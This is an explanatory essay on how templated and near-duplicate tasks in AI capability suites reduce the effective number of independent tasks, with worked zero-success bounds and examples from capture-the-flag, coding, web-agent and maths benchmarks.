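# Templated and near-duplicate tasks, and the effective number of independent tasks in an AI capability suite

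## Why does it matter whether the tasks in a suite are independent?

Developers and outside testers measure what an AI model can do by giving it a suite, a set of tasks that test a capability such as programming or breaking into computer systems, and counting how many it completes. They often report an average score. If the capability is dangerous, they may instead hope to report that the model failed every task and so probably lacks the capability. Adding tasks strengthens either conclusion only to the extent that each task provides new evidence, and many suites contain tasks that closely resemble one another. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tracks AI progress with 228 software tasks, which fall into 79 groups of related tasks (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The right number to use in a statistical formula could be 228, 79 or something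 else, depending on how strongly results on related tasks are correlated and what the tester wants to conclude.

Two beginners' puzzles from computer security show how tasks can resemble each other. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver exploits a flaw planted in a program or system to recover a secret string, the flag. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that scoring is easy because the solver either has the flag or does not. *Challenge 4*, ahmedheltaher's public write-up of a puzzle from a 2022 beginners' contest, describes a short script that asks for a password and prints the flag if the password is right. The flaw is that anyone who opens the script can read a list of 100 candidate passwords, one of them correct, and try them all. According to the write-up, the script is almost identical to the one in the previous challenge, apart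 from the number of candidates, and the same method works again.

Suppose a suite includes both password-checker challenges and counts each as one task. Both follow one template, a pattern from which an author can make any number of tasks by changing names, values, files or surface form. Tasks in a suite that share a template, a codebase, a subtask or a solution step form a family, and each is a sibling of the others. The two password checkers are also near-duplicates, which means they are so similar that a model that solves one can almost certainly solve the other.

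Siblings need not be that close. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) built families by rewriting the source code of existing challenges while leaving the flaw in place. Models coped well when only the variable names changed, but they rarely solved a version that an obfuscation tool had encrypted and compressed, although the same exploit works on both. Honarvar and colleagues contrast their families with the challenges in Cybench and InterCode, which they call "all independent tasks". Yet they give one description of the solution to InterCode's challenges 30 to 34, which is to derive a password from a check written into the code or remove the check. Five tasks that share a solution are hard to call statistically independent.

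### What failure on every task rules out

Suppose a model attempts n tasks and fails all of them. Its success rate p on tasks of this kind need not be zero, since a model that succeeds one time in a hundred will usually fail ten tasks in a row. What the tester can do is rule out rates so high that an unbroken run of failures would have been a surprise. If the tasks are independent, the chance of failing all n is (1 − p)^n. A tester working at 95% confidence rejects every p for which this chance falls below 5%. The highest rate that survives satisfies

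(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the zero-success bound. It has a convenient approximation. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So p ≈ 3/n. (The 95% describes the method and is not a probability about this particular model: if the true rate lies above the bound, fewer than one suite in twenty drawn this way would produce total failure.)

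Medical researchers have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons reporting n operations without a complication use 3/n as the upper bound on the complication rate when n is above 30. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests of AI models for harmful output. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174. The same calculation applies when the event is a captured flag.

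A hypothetical suite has 40 capture-the-flag challenges in 8 families of 5, with each family built from one template, such as a password checker or a simple cipher. A model fails all 40. If the tasks are independent, n is 40 and the bound is 7.2%. But if any model solves either all five tasks in a family or none, the 40 failures give the tester only eight independent results, so n is 8 and the bound is 31%.

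| Independent tasks, all failed | Zero-success bound (95%) | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |

The gap between 7.2% and 31% is large enough to change a decision. A model that would succeed at one challenge in five has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of scoring 0 out of 40 if the tasks are independent, and about a 1 in 6 chance if they amount to only eight independent tasks.

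### What independence means

Whether tasks are independent depends on how they came into the suite together, so nobody can tell by inspecting one task alone. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score then estimates the model's success rate across the whole population, which is the skill the tester cares about. If that rate is p, two draws are independent when knowing the model's result on one leaves its chance of success on the other at p.

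Two results are dependent, in the sense that invalidates the bound, if they would still be linked even if the tester knew p exactly. A tester who doesn't know p will grow more pessimistic about the second task after watching the model fail the first, because the failure is evidence that p is low. The same thing happens with independent tosses of a bent coin, so this change in expectation doesn't make the tasks dependent.

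Sibling tasks are linked in this way because they share whatever makes their template easy or hard. Nguyen and Fithian build this into their statistical model of METR's tasks. They treat a task's difficulty as the sum of a part predicted from the time a human professional needs, a part common to every task in the family, and a part specific to the task. If the common part is unusually large, every task in the family is harder. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same idea to success rates. Each cluster of questions has its own rate, which varies around the model's overall rate, and more variation between clusters means a stronger correlation between questions in the same cluster.

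The within-family correlation, ρ, measures how much more results on two siblings agree than results on tasks from different families. The invented suite has 40 independent tasks at ρ = 0 and only 8 at ρ = 1, where each family counts as one observation. Miller describes the corresponding correction to the error bars of an average score as a "sliding scale" between these extremes. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the zero-success bound also lies between its two extremes, but ρ alone doesn't determine where.

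Repeated attempts raise the same problem. Ten runs on each of the 40 challenges produce 400 results but no new tasks, so putting n = 400 into the formula gives a bound of 0.75% that the evidence does not support. Kaur similarly argues that a human expert who sends a model a hundred probes, adapting each to the previous answer, has run one trial rather than a hundred.

### New variants or new families

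The tester whose model failed all 40 challenges might want to predict how the model would do on new variants of the same eight templates, such as a sixth password checker or a sixth cipher. Or the tester might want to predict how it would do on challenges from templates that aren't in the suite.

Statisticians face this choice whenever their data come in groups. *Cross-validation FAQ* (Vehtari, 2020) discusses it for cross-validation, which means holding back part of the data and testing how well a statistical model predicts it. Holding back single observations suits someone who wants to predict new individuals in existing groups, while holding back a whole group at a time better suits predicting new groups. In Vehtari's example of brain recordings, a good model of the signals already collected is useful, but it is scientifically more interesting to know whether the model works for new brains.

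For fresh variants of the same eight families, correlation between siblings does not weaken the 7.2% bound. The families are now a fixed list, each with its own success rate q, and the variants within a family are independent draws at that rate, provided the author generates them separately. The chance of failing all 40 tasks is the product of eight terms of the form (1 − q)^5. For any given average of the eight rates, this product is largest when the rates are all equal, by the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, and it then equals (1 − average)^40. An average above 7.2% would therefore make total failure less than 5% likely. This bound applies to the average over the eight families. For the password checkers alone, the tester has only five failures, and the bound is 45%.

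Siblings help much less in predicting performance on new families. That performance is an average over all the templates that might have gone into the suite, and the tester has only eight draws from them. If a model can solve every variant of one template in five and no variant of the rest, the chance that all eight templates are beyond it is 0.8^8, or 17%. Adding more siblings to each family doesn't change that chance, but adding a ninth template lowers it to 13%. If all eight are beyond the model, the tester would be right to infer from the 40 failures that it would fail the next password checker, but wrong to infer that it would fail on new families, because it would solve about a fifth of the challenges built on other templates.

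Claims about a capability usually concern new families of tasks. Goemans and colleagues set out a template for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, here because the system is unable to do harm. Their example of a risk is that a model helps a person without technical expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The capture-the-flag suites are only proxies, and they are adequate only if failing them strongly indicates that the model would fail at the real task. *Safety Cases* (2024) frames the inability claim more broadly, as covering "any realistic deployment setting", which would include attacks that don't fit the eight templates a test author chose.

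METR used the same reasoning to compute its error bars. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) resampled the data many times, drawing first task families, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task. Resampling whole families makes the error bars reflect the uncertainty from which families happen to be in the suite.

The narrower target has legitimate uses. Honarvar and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that solves a challenge still solves it after superficial changes to the code, so testing 24 versions of one challenge was sensible. They state plainly that their families do not test new competencies.

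Even the 31% bound assumes that templates are drawn at random from all possible security problems. In practice, authors write the challenges that occur to them, and Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure could favour tasks on which the system does badly. Kaur makes the general point that, without some assumption linking the source of the test items to the conditions of use, zero occurrences in testing put no upper bound on the rate in use. Counting families rather than tasks as the draws corrects the sample size, but it doesn't make the eight families representative.

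### Three effective numbers

A suite has no single effective number of independent tasks. The number depends on how the results are used, and researchers have applied the phrase "effective number" to different uses.

The effective number for the average is the number of independent tasks whose average score would have the same variance as the actual suite's. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions generated from a set of rules, has an effective number of about 130, roughly a fortieth of the number of questions it contains.

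The effective number of axes is the number of equally strong, uncorrelated directions in which models differ on a suite. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a measure of this kind as 1.5 for BFCL, a function-calling test that lists 20 categories, and 29 for BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark with a single category label. The effective number depends on how models differ, so it can change with the choice of models even if the tasks stay the same.

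The effective number for total failure is the number of independent tasks that would give the same probability of failing every task as the actual suite does. For the invented suite, it is between 8 and 40 when the target is new families. It can differ from the effective number for the average, so Kaur describes using the average's effective number in a formula for zero events as a first-order heuristic.

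## How do tasks come to share content, and how common is it?

Task authors rarely write several hundred tasks from scratch. They fill in templates, borrow puzzles from contests, split long challenges into stages, and collect many bugs from one program. Each method produces families of related tasks, but what the tasks in a family share depends on the method.

WebArena is a suite of tasks on working copies of websites. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues asked annotators to write each request as a template with replaceable parts, and then to fill in the parts in several ways. The suite's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, a little over three tasks per template. Zhou and colleagues say that tasks from one template can require different steps, because the similarity lies mainly in the meaning of the request. This is plausible for a template that asks the model to create an account on one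 site that matches the user's account on another. The annotator can fill in Reddit and GitLab, or GitLab and an online shop, and each site has its own forms. It is less plausible for another of their requests, which asks how much the user spent on food in March 2023, because a version about April would take nearly the same clicks.

A long challenge can also become several tasks if its author scores the stages separately. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a suite of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions. Many were too hard for the models of the time, so *Cybench* also splits every challenge into a sequence of questions that lead up to the flag. In one challenge, the model has to get past a website login that requires a one-time password. The questions ask which file contains the account credentials, which file contains the flaw in the password check, which operator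 in that file is at fault, what type of value gets past the check, and finally what the flag is. All five concern one program and one exploit, and the model keeps its memory from one question to the next. A model can still fail one question and pass the next. For example, the third question names the file that answers the second, and GPT-4o recovered after getting the second wrong in a run printed in the paper.

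*CT0* (2026), which describes a small model for cybersecurity, scores Cybench's 171 subtasks individually. Whole challenges had stopped separating the strongest models, which solved 27 or 28 out of 33 with three attempts at each. The best reference model scored 56.1% on subtasks, which leaves room to measure progress, but the 171 results come from only 40 challenges. In *EvoClawBench*, Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) deliberately group related problems to test whether a model can learn a reusable procedure from its own work. They average scores over the 100 tasks, which contain 502 sub-problems.

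In programming suites, tasks often share a codebase. In SWE-bench Verified, models must fix 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that the web framework Django supplies nearly half of the tasks and the five largest projects over 80%. Django's share is smaller in the full suite, which has 2,294 tasks according to the SWE-bench website. Epoch AI, a research group, counts 850 Django images, or packaged test environments. If each image corresponds to one task, Django's share is 37%.

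Two Django bugs may have little to do with each other, so these tasks are probably less closely related than two password checkers. But familiarity with how Django's code is organised helps a model on all of them. Brand and Denain think models have probably been trained on these projects, and even on the specific bugs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the suite as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

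Tasks can also share a procedure while looking different. *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 166 office tasks in 20 families of eight or nine. To make them, the researchers reduced realistic tasks from earlier suites to workflows of five to eight operations, with labels such as "read", "compute" and "output", and recorded which operations depend on which. They then removed file names, business terms and other particulars. One AI agent wrote new tasks around each workflow in other business settings, and a second agent reviewed them. In the main experiment, the model being tested also writes down lessons after each task and carries them to the next task in the family. A bad lesson from the first task can therefore hurt performance on later ones, which links the results more closely than the shared workflow alone would.

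| Suite | Items | Groups | Items per group | What siblings share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 tasks | 241 templates | 3.4 | The form of the request |
| Cybench, scored by stage | 171 subtasks | 40 challenges | 4.3 | One program and one exploit |
| EvoClawBench | 502 sub-problems | 100 tasks | 5.0 | A repeated procedure |
| SkillFlow | 166 tasks | 20 workflows | 8.3 | The order of operations |
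| SWE-bench Verified | 500 tasks | 12 codebases | 42 | Code and conventions |

METR's suite, with about three tasks per family, falls just below this range. These counts come from suites with a known structure, so they can't show how common families are elsewhere. A suite with no published families may still contain some, as InterCode does.

### Families inside a capture-the-flag suite

Honarvar and colleagues call the challenges in Cybench and InterCode independent, presumably meaning that nobody made one challenge by rewriting another's code. Even in that sense, the description is doubtful for InterCode's challenges 30 to 34, which share a solution.

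InterCode's 100 challenges come from picoCTF, a computer security contest for high-school students. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues report in *Language Agents as Hackers* that two of them assembled the collection in six hours. They solved each problem on the contest's website, rebuilt it in their own test environment and solved it again there. These steps establish that each challenge works, but they do not include comparing the challenges with one another.

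In 2022 a beginners' edition of picoCTF included five password checkers named PW Crack. Their source, number and described solution suggest that they are InterCode's tasks 30 to 34. In the first, anyone who opens the script can read the password, as solivaquaant's *PW Crack 1* shows. The second stores the password as character codes, which RHHSCS's *PW Crack 2* decodes with one line of Python. The third script contains a hash of the password, which the solver can't reverse, and seven candidates, so RHHSCS's *PW Crack 3* recommends trying them all. The fourth, which ahmedheltaher wrote up, has 100 candidates. The fifth moves the candidates to a separate file, which solivaquaant's *PW Crack 5* calls the main difference from the previous two.

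A progression like this makes sense in a contest that teaches, because each puzzle adds a little to the one before. But a suite that imports the whole series counts it as five tasks. Some of the five are also more alike than others. The same loop over a list of passwords solves the last three, while the first two require only reading the script. RHHSCS points out that PW Crack 2 also uses the same encoding as Glitch Cat, an earlier challenge outside the series. A task can belong to two families, so any list that assigns each task to exactly one is a simplification.

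Families can also span suites. Cybench's *Primary Knowledge* and InterCode's challenge 79 both require the solver to decrypt a message in RSA, a widely used encryption system. The first requires this once and the second three times, with different keys. Pooling the two suites for a larger sample therefore adds a task that repeats a step. Cybench may also have families of its own. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) lists the tasks noisy-crc and noisier-crc, from the same 2023 competition, and the second appears from its name to be a sequel to the first.

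Filters unrelated to task families can still increase one family's share of a suite. Inspect Evals' *InterCode CTF*, a version of the suite for a public testing framework, leaves out 22 challenges that need internet access, so every remaining family has more weight. Honarvar and colleagues filtered much harder, keeping only Python challenges that models could already solve and that their software could rewrite and check. The five password checkers passed every filter, which raised their share from 5 of InterCode's 100 challenges to 5 of the 16 that Honarvar and colleagues used.

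### Finding families before any model runs

A tester who suspects that a suite contains families of tasks can look for them by examining the tasks. The easiest evidence to get is the author's labels, such as WebArena's template numbers. But these labels record only the sharing that the author had in mind, and nobody labels tasks from the same family that appear in different suites.

Checking a task's provenance, meaning the contest, codebase or person it came from, takes nearly as little effort. It would lead a tester to the PW Crack series, but it wouldn't connect the two RSA challenges, which come from different contests. It can also group too many tasks together, since all 100 InterCode challenges come from picoCTF and nobody would treat them as one family.

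Comparing the wording of tasks identifies the five password checkers as similar, since all of them begin with "Can you crack the password to get the flag?" It also overstates the similarity of some pairs. For example, a picoCTF dataset on Hugging Face lists two challenges that both ask the solver to fix a syntax error in a Python script. Judging by their hints and flags, one script has faulty indentation and the other uses an assignment where it needs a comparison. Comparing wording understates the similarity of sibling tasks in SkillFlow, which follow the same workflow but use different business vocabulary.

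An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Comparing embeddings can match two paraphrases that have few words in common. But embeddings also reflect subject matter, so two unrelated finance tasks may have more similar embeddings than a finance task and a task with the same workflow in another field. Zhao and colleagues used embeddings to find reference material for their tasks, and relied on human annotators to identify the workflows.

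The result of a code comparison depends heavily on which code the tester compares. Several picoCTF scripts contain the same decryption function, str_xor, and come with hints to ignore it. A program that looks for copied code would report a match there, even though the function has no bearing on the difficulty. It would also rate two Django tasks as almost identical because they share nearly the whole codebase, even if their bugs are unrelated. And it can miss tasks that really are variants of the same task, such as the encrypted and compressed versions that Honarvar and colleagues made of existing challenges.

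The tools a task gives the model are another clue in suites where they vary, but every Cybench challenge gives the model the same Linux command line.

### How the clues disagree in AgentMercury

Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *AgentMercury*, compared several of these clues on a collection of 43,300 office tasks they generated for training AI agents. They built 4,326 simulated companies, each with its own software for things like email, billing and customer records, and made about ten tasks for each company. In each task, the model has to investigate some matter and, where necessary, change the company's records. The obvious way to group these tasks into families is by company.

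Jeong and Yoon first compared the task descriptions using TF-IDF, a standard method that represents a text by its words and gives more weight to rare ones. The tasks formed visible clumps on a two-dimensional map of the results, which Jeong and Yoon divided into nine clusters. The clusters had almost the same composition. Tasks about customer records made up between 53% and 61% of each cluster, and the share of tasks from an account manager was similarly constant. Jeong and Yoon conclude that the distance between texts is a poor guide to variety in this collection, because the descriptions share a template.

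They then represented each task by the list of tools it offers. This time the tasks separated clearly into groups for customer records, billing, project management and support. Tool lists were almost certain to produce this separation, since billing tasks come with billing tools. Tool lists are also coarse. Every company has the same ten core tools, for looking up staff and for using email and Slack, and four more for each additional type of record, so the number of tools takes only five values, from 10 to 26. Both comparisons look only at the contents of the tasks, so they don't show which grouping better predicts the tasks that a model will pass or fail together.

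Jeong and Yoon also looked for near-duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two task descriptions was 0.13, which suggests a varied collection. But the typical task had a nearest neighbour with a similarity of 0.83, and 8.3% of tasks, about 3,600, had a neighbour above 0.99. This is possible because a task can have one near-duplicate and still differ from the other 43,000. Checking each task's nearest neighbour is therefore a better way to find duplicates than averaging over all pairs, which can hide them.

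Only 17% of the near-twin pairs came from within one company. Jeong and Yoon calculate that about 78% would have if the near-twins were simply tasks from the same company. They attribute much of the 83% that spanned companies to task templates that recur across companies. A tester who treated each company as a family would have counted all of these cross-company pairs as independent.

Jeong and Yoon's two main findings are in slight tension. If wording is a poor guide to variety, two tasks with almost the same wording may still require the model to find and change different records. Their near-twins are best treated as pairs to inspect, since some may not be near-duplicates.

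### Comparing reference solutions

A tester can inspect such a pair by comparing the solutions, which many suites make possible. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every Cybench challenge to prove that it was solvable, and SWE-bench keeps the human programmer's original fix for each bug. Solutions show what makes a task hard better than titles or wording do. Honarvar and colleagues' one-line summaries are enough to reveal both the password family and the RSA pair, although the RSA challenges come from different suites.

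Whether tasks look like siblings depends on how finely the tester describes their steps. A great many office tasks would look like siblings if the steps were just "read", "compute" and "output", but even PW Crack 1 and PW Crack 2 differ when compared by their exact code. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by giving their annotators a fixed vocabulary of operations and written rules, which takes expert time that a large suite's developer may not have.

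A reference solution also leaves out some of what a solver needs. The fix for a Django bug may be five lines long and show nothing of the search for the right file, which is where knowledge of the codebase helps. A model also doesn't have to follow the reference. The password checkers can be solved by two routes, and two tasks may share content for a model that takes one route but not for a model that takes the other.

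## Do tasks that share content succeed and fail together?

Shared content weakens a suite's evidence only if it makes the tasks' results agree. The most direct test is to make controlled variants of one task and run the same models on every version. Honarvar and colleagues did this with capture-the-flag challenges.

### One challenge in 24 versions

Honarvar and colleagues started from 16 Python challenges, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode. Their rewriting program, Evolve-CTF, can rename everything in a challenge's code, insert redundant code or misleading comments, combine several kinds of insertion, and pass the result through a third-party obfuscator. Combining these steps gives each challenge a family of 24 versions, including the original. The program runs the challenge's reference solution on each new version to confirm that the solution still works.

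The models were 13 configurations of nine systems released between June and December 2025. Each configuration attempted every version five times, for a total of 24,960 runs, or 1,040 for each kind of rewrite. A run failed if the model submitted three wrong flags or used up 200,000 tokens. InterCode's challenges also had a limit of 50 messages.

| Version of the challenge | Runs that found the flag | 90% interval |
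|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 96.7–99.3% |
| Renamed | 97.3% | 95.8–98.9% |
| Combined insertions | 64.0% | 58.9–69.2% |
| Renamed, then combined insertions | 55.7% | 50.3–61.1% |
| Obfuscated | 28.4% | 22.8–33.9% |

Renaming hardly changes the work a challenge requires. Across all models, the runs on original challenges used 4,440 tool calls and the runs on renamed ones used 4,535, mostly to run Python, print files and list folders. A tester who has seen a model solve the original learns almost nothing from seeing it solve the renamed version, so the two are near-duplicates. A single kind of insertion also made little difference, with success between 88.5% and 97.0%. Combined insertions were harder because the model had to find the few relevant lines in a cluttered program. Tool calls nearly doubled to 8,776, and a text-search command went from outside the ten most used tools to second.

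The obfuscator adds a task before the original one, since the model must first recognise that the code is compressed and write a script to unpack it. Honarvar and colleagues compared two attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at an obfuscated RSA challenge. In one, the script worked and the model then solved the challenge fairly easily. In the other, the script had a syntax error, and the model tried several approaches that failed before it wrote a working script. By then it had too few tokens left to finish.

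An obfuscated sibling is therefore partly a new task, and the new part also appears in other families. For example, an obfuscated password checker and an obfuscated RSA challenge both require unpacking, although their originals are unrelated. Grouping tasks by their originals would miss this link.

The 28.4% average combines two groups of challenges with very different results. In three of the 16, the model only has to run a supplied script, which still works when obfuscated, and models had no difficulty with any version. If they solved these three essentially every time, their success rate on the other 13 obfuscated challenges was only about 12%. A typical family among those 13 splits into 12 unobfuscated versions that models mostly solved and 12 obfuscated versions that they mostly failed. Obfuscation therefore produced near-duplicates of the challenges that could be solved by running the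 code, but largely new tasks where the model had to read it.

Agreement between siblings also depends on the token limit. Running out of tokens caused 97.9% of all failures, while wrong flags caused only 1.1%. A higher limit, or a newer model that unpacks code more efficiently, would turn some of these failures into successes, and the obfuscated siblings would then agree with their originals more often.

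### What solvable challenges cannot show

The high success rates on the original and renamed versions are weak evidence that their results are correlated. Both versions nearly always pass, so their results would agree in about 95% of runs even if they were independent. There were too few failures on either version to show whether failures coincide. The reason to call the versions near-duplicates is that the success rate barely changed and the amount of work was similar.

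Failures were rare because Honarvar and colleagues kept only challenges that strong models could already solve. Of the Python challenges they considered, 19 of 20 from InterCode met this criterion, but only 2 of 18 from Cybench did. The models almost never solved the others. Honarvar and colleagues also excluded a few more InterCode challenges for technical reasons.

This selection removed the cases that matter most to a tester whose model has failed everything. If a model can't work out how to break a cipher, renaming variables or adding redundant loops won't help, so it would presumably fail all 24 versions for the same reason. The experiment could show siblings diverging from an original that models could solve, but it provides little evidence about whole families failing because one key idea is missing. Such failures make a long run of failures look more informative than it is.

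### Shared libraries in BigCodeBench

BigCodeBench has 1,140 practical programming tasks, many of which use the same software libraries. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao used results from 153 models to check whether tasks with the same libraries also have similar patterns of success. For each pair of tasks, they calculated the library overlap (the number of libraries both tasks use divided by the number either uses) and the correlation between the two tasks' results across models. Overlap barely predicted correlation, with a relationship between the two measures of only 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Library overlap, difference in difficulty and solution length together explained 10.6% of the variance in correlation between tasks.

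A sampling experiment led to the same conclusion. Sha and Zhao drew 100 tasks that all use pandas, a library for handling tables of data, and found that models differed along about 18 effective axes. When they drew 100 tasks from pandas and six other libraries, they found about 19. Results also varied as much among tasks with exactly the same combination of libraries as among randomly chosen tasks.

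BigCodeBench contains redundant tasks, but grouping tasks by library label doesn't identify them. When Sha and Zhao chose the 100 tasks whose results were most alike, the effective number of axes fell to about 10. Part of that fall is probably due to chance, since choosing tasks by their results also picks up coincidental matches.

They attribute the remaining 89% of the variance to the logical structure of the tasks, such as the algorithm a task calls for. This is plausible, but they did not measure logical structure, and some of the remainder must be noise, which no description of the tasks could predict. With 153 models, the measured correlation between two unrelated tasks typically differs from zero by about 0.08, and the average size of a correlation in BigCodeBench is only 0.13.

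The result is compatible with near-duplicates in Evolve-CTF because tasks that share a library have much less in common than tasks that share an exploit. Two pandas tasks can require quite different computations, and a model that knows the library may still get either one wrong. Sha and Zhao found stronger correlations in SWE-bench, with an average size of 0.27, and suggest this is because its tasks all follow the same routine of reading a bug report, finding the code, editing it and testing the change. The two suites also differ in the models tested, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the routine.

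Tasks that look different can also test the same skill. The function-calling test BFCL has separate categories for simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, yet models' scores in these categories correlate at up to 0.84. This figure isn't comparable to BigCodeBench's 0.13, because each category score is an average over many questions and so contains less noise than a single result.

### Scoring whole families

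Suites that publish results by family provide a more direct check. AppWorld tests whether an AI agent can operate simulated everyday apps. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) reports that AppWorld has 750 tasks from 250 scenarios. A scenario is a template, such as a request to buy a shirt in a certain colour and size. According to *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a program fills in the values and sets up the user's data for each task.

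Each scenario has three variants. *SkillForge* (2026) defines the two scores that researchers report. Task goal completion is the percentage of individual tasks the agent completes. Scenario goal completion is the percentage of scenarios in which it completes all three variants.

An agent can be scored on the share of tasks it completes and on the share of scenarios in which it completes all three variants. Comparing the two scores shows how correlated its results on the variants are. Suppose an agent completes 60% of tasks. If its results on the variants are independent, it should complete all three in 0.6³, or about 22%, of scenarios. If the variants always pass or fail together, it should complete all three in 60% of scenarios. A scenario score of 40% would indicate substantial correlation.

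The two scores don't determine how often siblings fail together. In this example, the agent completes 180 of the 300 tasks in 100 scenarios. The 40 fully completed scenarios account for 120 of these successes, leaving 60 for the other 60 scenarios. The agent might succeed once in each, so that no scenario fails completely, or twice in each of 30 scenarios and never in the other 30. Measuring total failure would require a third score, the percentage of scenarios in which every variant fails.

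Household tasks for a simulated robot provide clearer evidence of joint failure. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) varied the scene and objects to make ten tasks from each template in each of two simulators. An AI model chooses the robot's actions, and a fixed program carries them out. In one simulator, GPT-6 Astra never succeeded on the template that requires washing a dirty dish and putting it away, but always succeeded on the one that requires opening a container that at first opens only partway. In the other simulator, its success rate was lowest for cooling an object and putting it somewhere (3.3%) and highest for switching on a device (90%).

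Chance can't plausibly account for this spread. GPT-6 Astra's average success on single-template tasks in the first simulator was about 53%. If templates made no difference, its chance of failing all ten tasks from a given template would be about 1 in 2,000, and the chance of seeing even one such template among the simulator's 32 would be under 2%. The same templates also tended to be easy or hard for the other models. The extremes of the range establish that results on tasks from the same template were linked, but they don't determine ρ.

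These siblings share a procedure. Washing a dish and storing it takes the same sequence of actions in every kitchen, even though the rooms look different. The suite also contains 200 composite tasks, which chain two or three subtasks, so a composite task that includes dishwashing shares content with the dishwashing family and with other families.

A model that rarely succeeds can fail every task in a family by chance, so such failures are less informative about whether related tasks fail together. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes a vision test with 17 types of task and five items of each type. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 items and scored zero on 11 of the 17 types. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the items, about 9.6 types would have had none. Eleven is only slightly more, so these results provide little evidence that items of the same type succeed or fail together.

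An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) reports how consistently coding agents succeeded or failed when they attempted the same software issue several times. The correlation between attempts was at least 0.71 in each of four settings. Nothing is more similar to a task than a repeat of it, so a tester who scores single runs should not expect near-duplicates to correlate much more strongly than repeats do. Where repeats correlate at 0.71, two tasks that correlate at 0.7 are practically the same task.

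Some researchers allow for shared templates without first measuring the correlation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) calculates its error bars by treating 47 templates, rather than the 201 tasks built from them, as the independent units. The resulting 95% interval can be wide. For one of its main comparisons, a difference of about 30 percentage points, it runs from about 10 to 53.

### Variants of one mathematics problem

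School math problems can form a different kind of family, in which the method stays the same and the numbers change. In GSM-Symbolic (2025), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 word problems into templates and made 50 variants of each. They tested 25 models, found that performance declined on the variants, and suggested that the models could not reason properly. On this reading, problems from the same template often do not succeed together, because a model that solves the familiar wording fails when the names and numbers change.

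A later reanalysis weakened that conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the models again and treated all questions from one template as a cluster. Their statistical model gave each template its own baseline difficulty, and they resampled whole templates to estimate uncertainty. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and once Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. (They tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, all of them old by now.)

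Interpretations of the original finding still differ. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, a successor from October 2026, describes it as a significant drop caused by surface changes. Either way, an average drop is a poor measure of correlation. A model could score 80% on both the originals and the variants while failing different templates each time, or it could score lower on every variant and still do worst on the same templates.

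Variation within each template bears more directly on the question. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 variants from each of 100 GSM-Symbolic templates, and did the same with finance and engineering problems. One template asks how long it takes a cook to peel and sauté a quantity of food, and the variants change the cook, the food, the amounts and the times. They estimated a variant's difficulty from how far the model's response departed from its correct responses to other variants of the same template, then searched for names and numbers that maximised this estimate. Accuracy fell by up to five times as much on the resulting variants as on randomly chosen ones.

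So some siblings in a template can be much harder than others, even though the same method solves them all. In the examples that Mondorf and colleagues examined, moderately difficult variants mostly led to small arithmetic errors, while the hardest often led to severe failures of reasoning. But their search was designed to find hard variants, and an author who fills in a template at random would rarely choose such difficult values. Random siblings should therefore succeed and fail together more often than these results suggest. The models they tested were also far weaker than those of late 2026.

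If arithmetic is why a model's results differ between siblings, letting it calculate by running code should make those results more consistent. Długosz and colleagues found that larger numbers no longer had a significant effect when they asked models to write a Python function. But *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), which compared three methods on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, found that ordinary step-by-step reasoning was slightly more stable across variants than either method that runs code. The differences were not statistically significant, so this result neither refutes the arithmetic explanation nor supports the idea that running code would make siblings interchangeable.

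### When the shared step decides the result

Similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together when they share a step that the model may be unable to do. Similarity matters much less when the model can nearly always do the shared part and fails on details specific to each task.

To see how large the difference can be, suppose every task in a family requires one shared step and one step of its own. The model can do the shared step in a fraction c of families. In those families, it completes each task's own step with probability s, independently of the other tasks. Its overall success rate is cs.

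Two siblings both succeed with probability cs², compared with c²s² for tasks from different families. Dividing the difference by the variance of a single result, cs(1 − cs), gives the within-family correlation:

ρ = s(1 − c) / (1 − cs).

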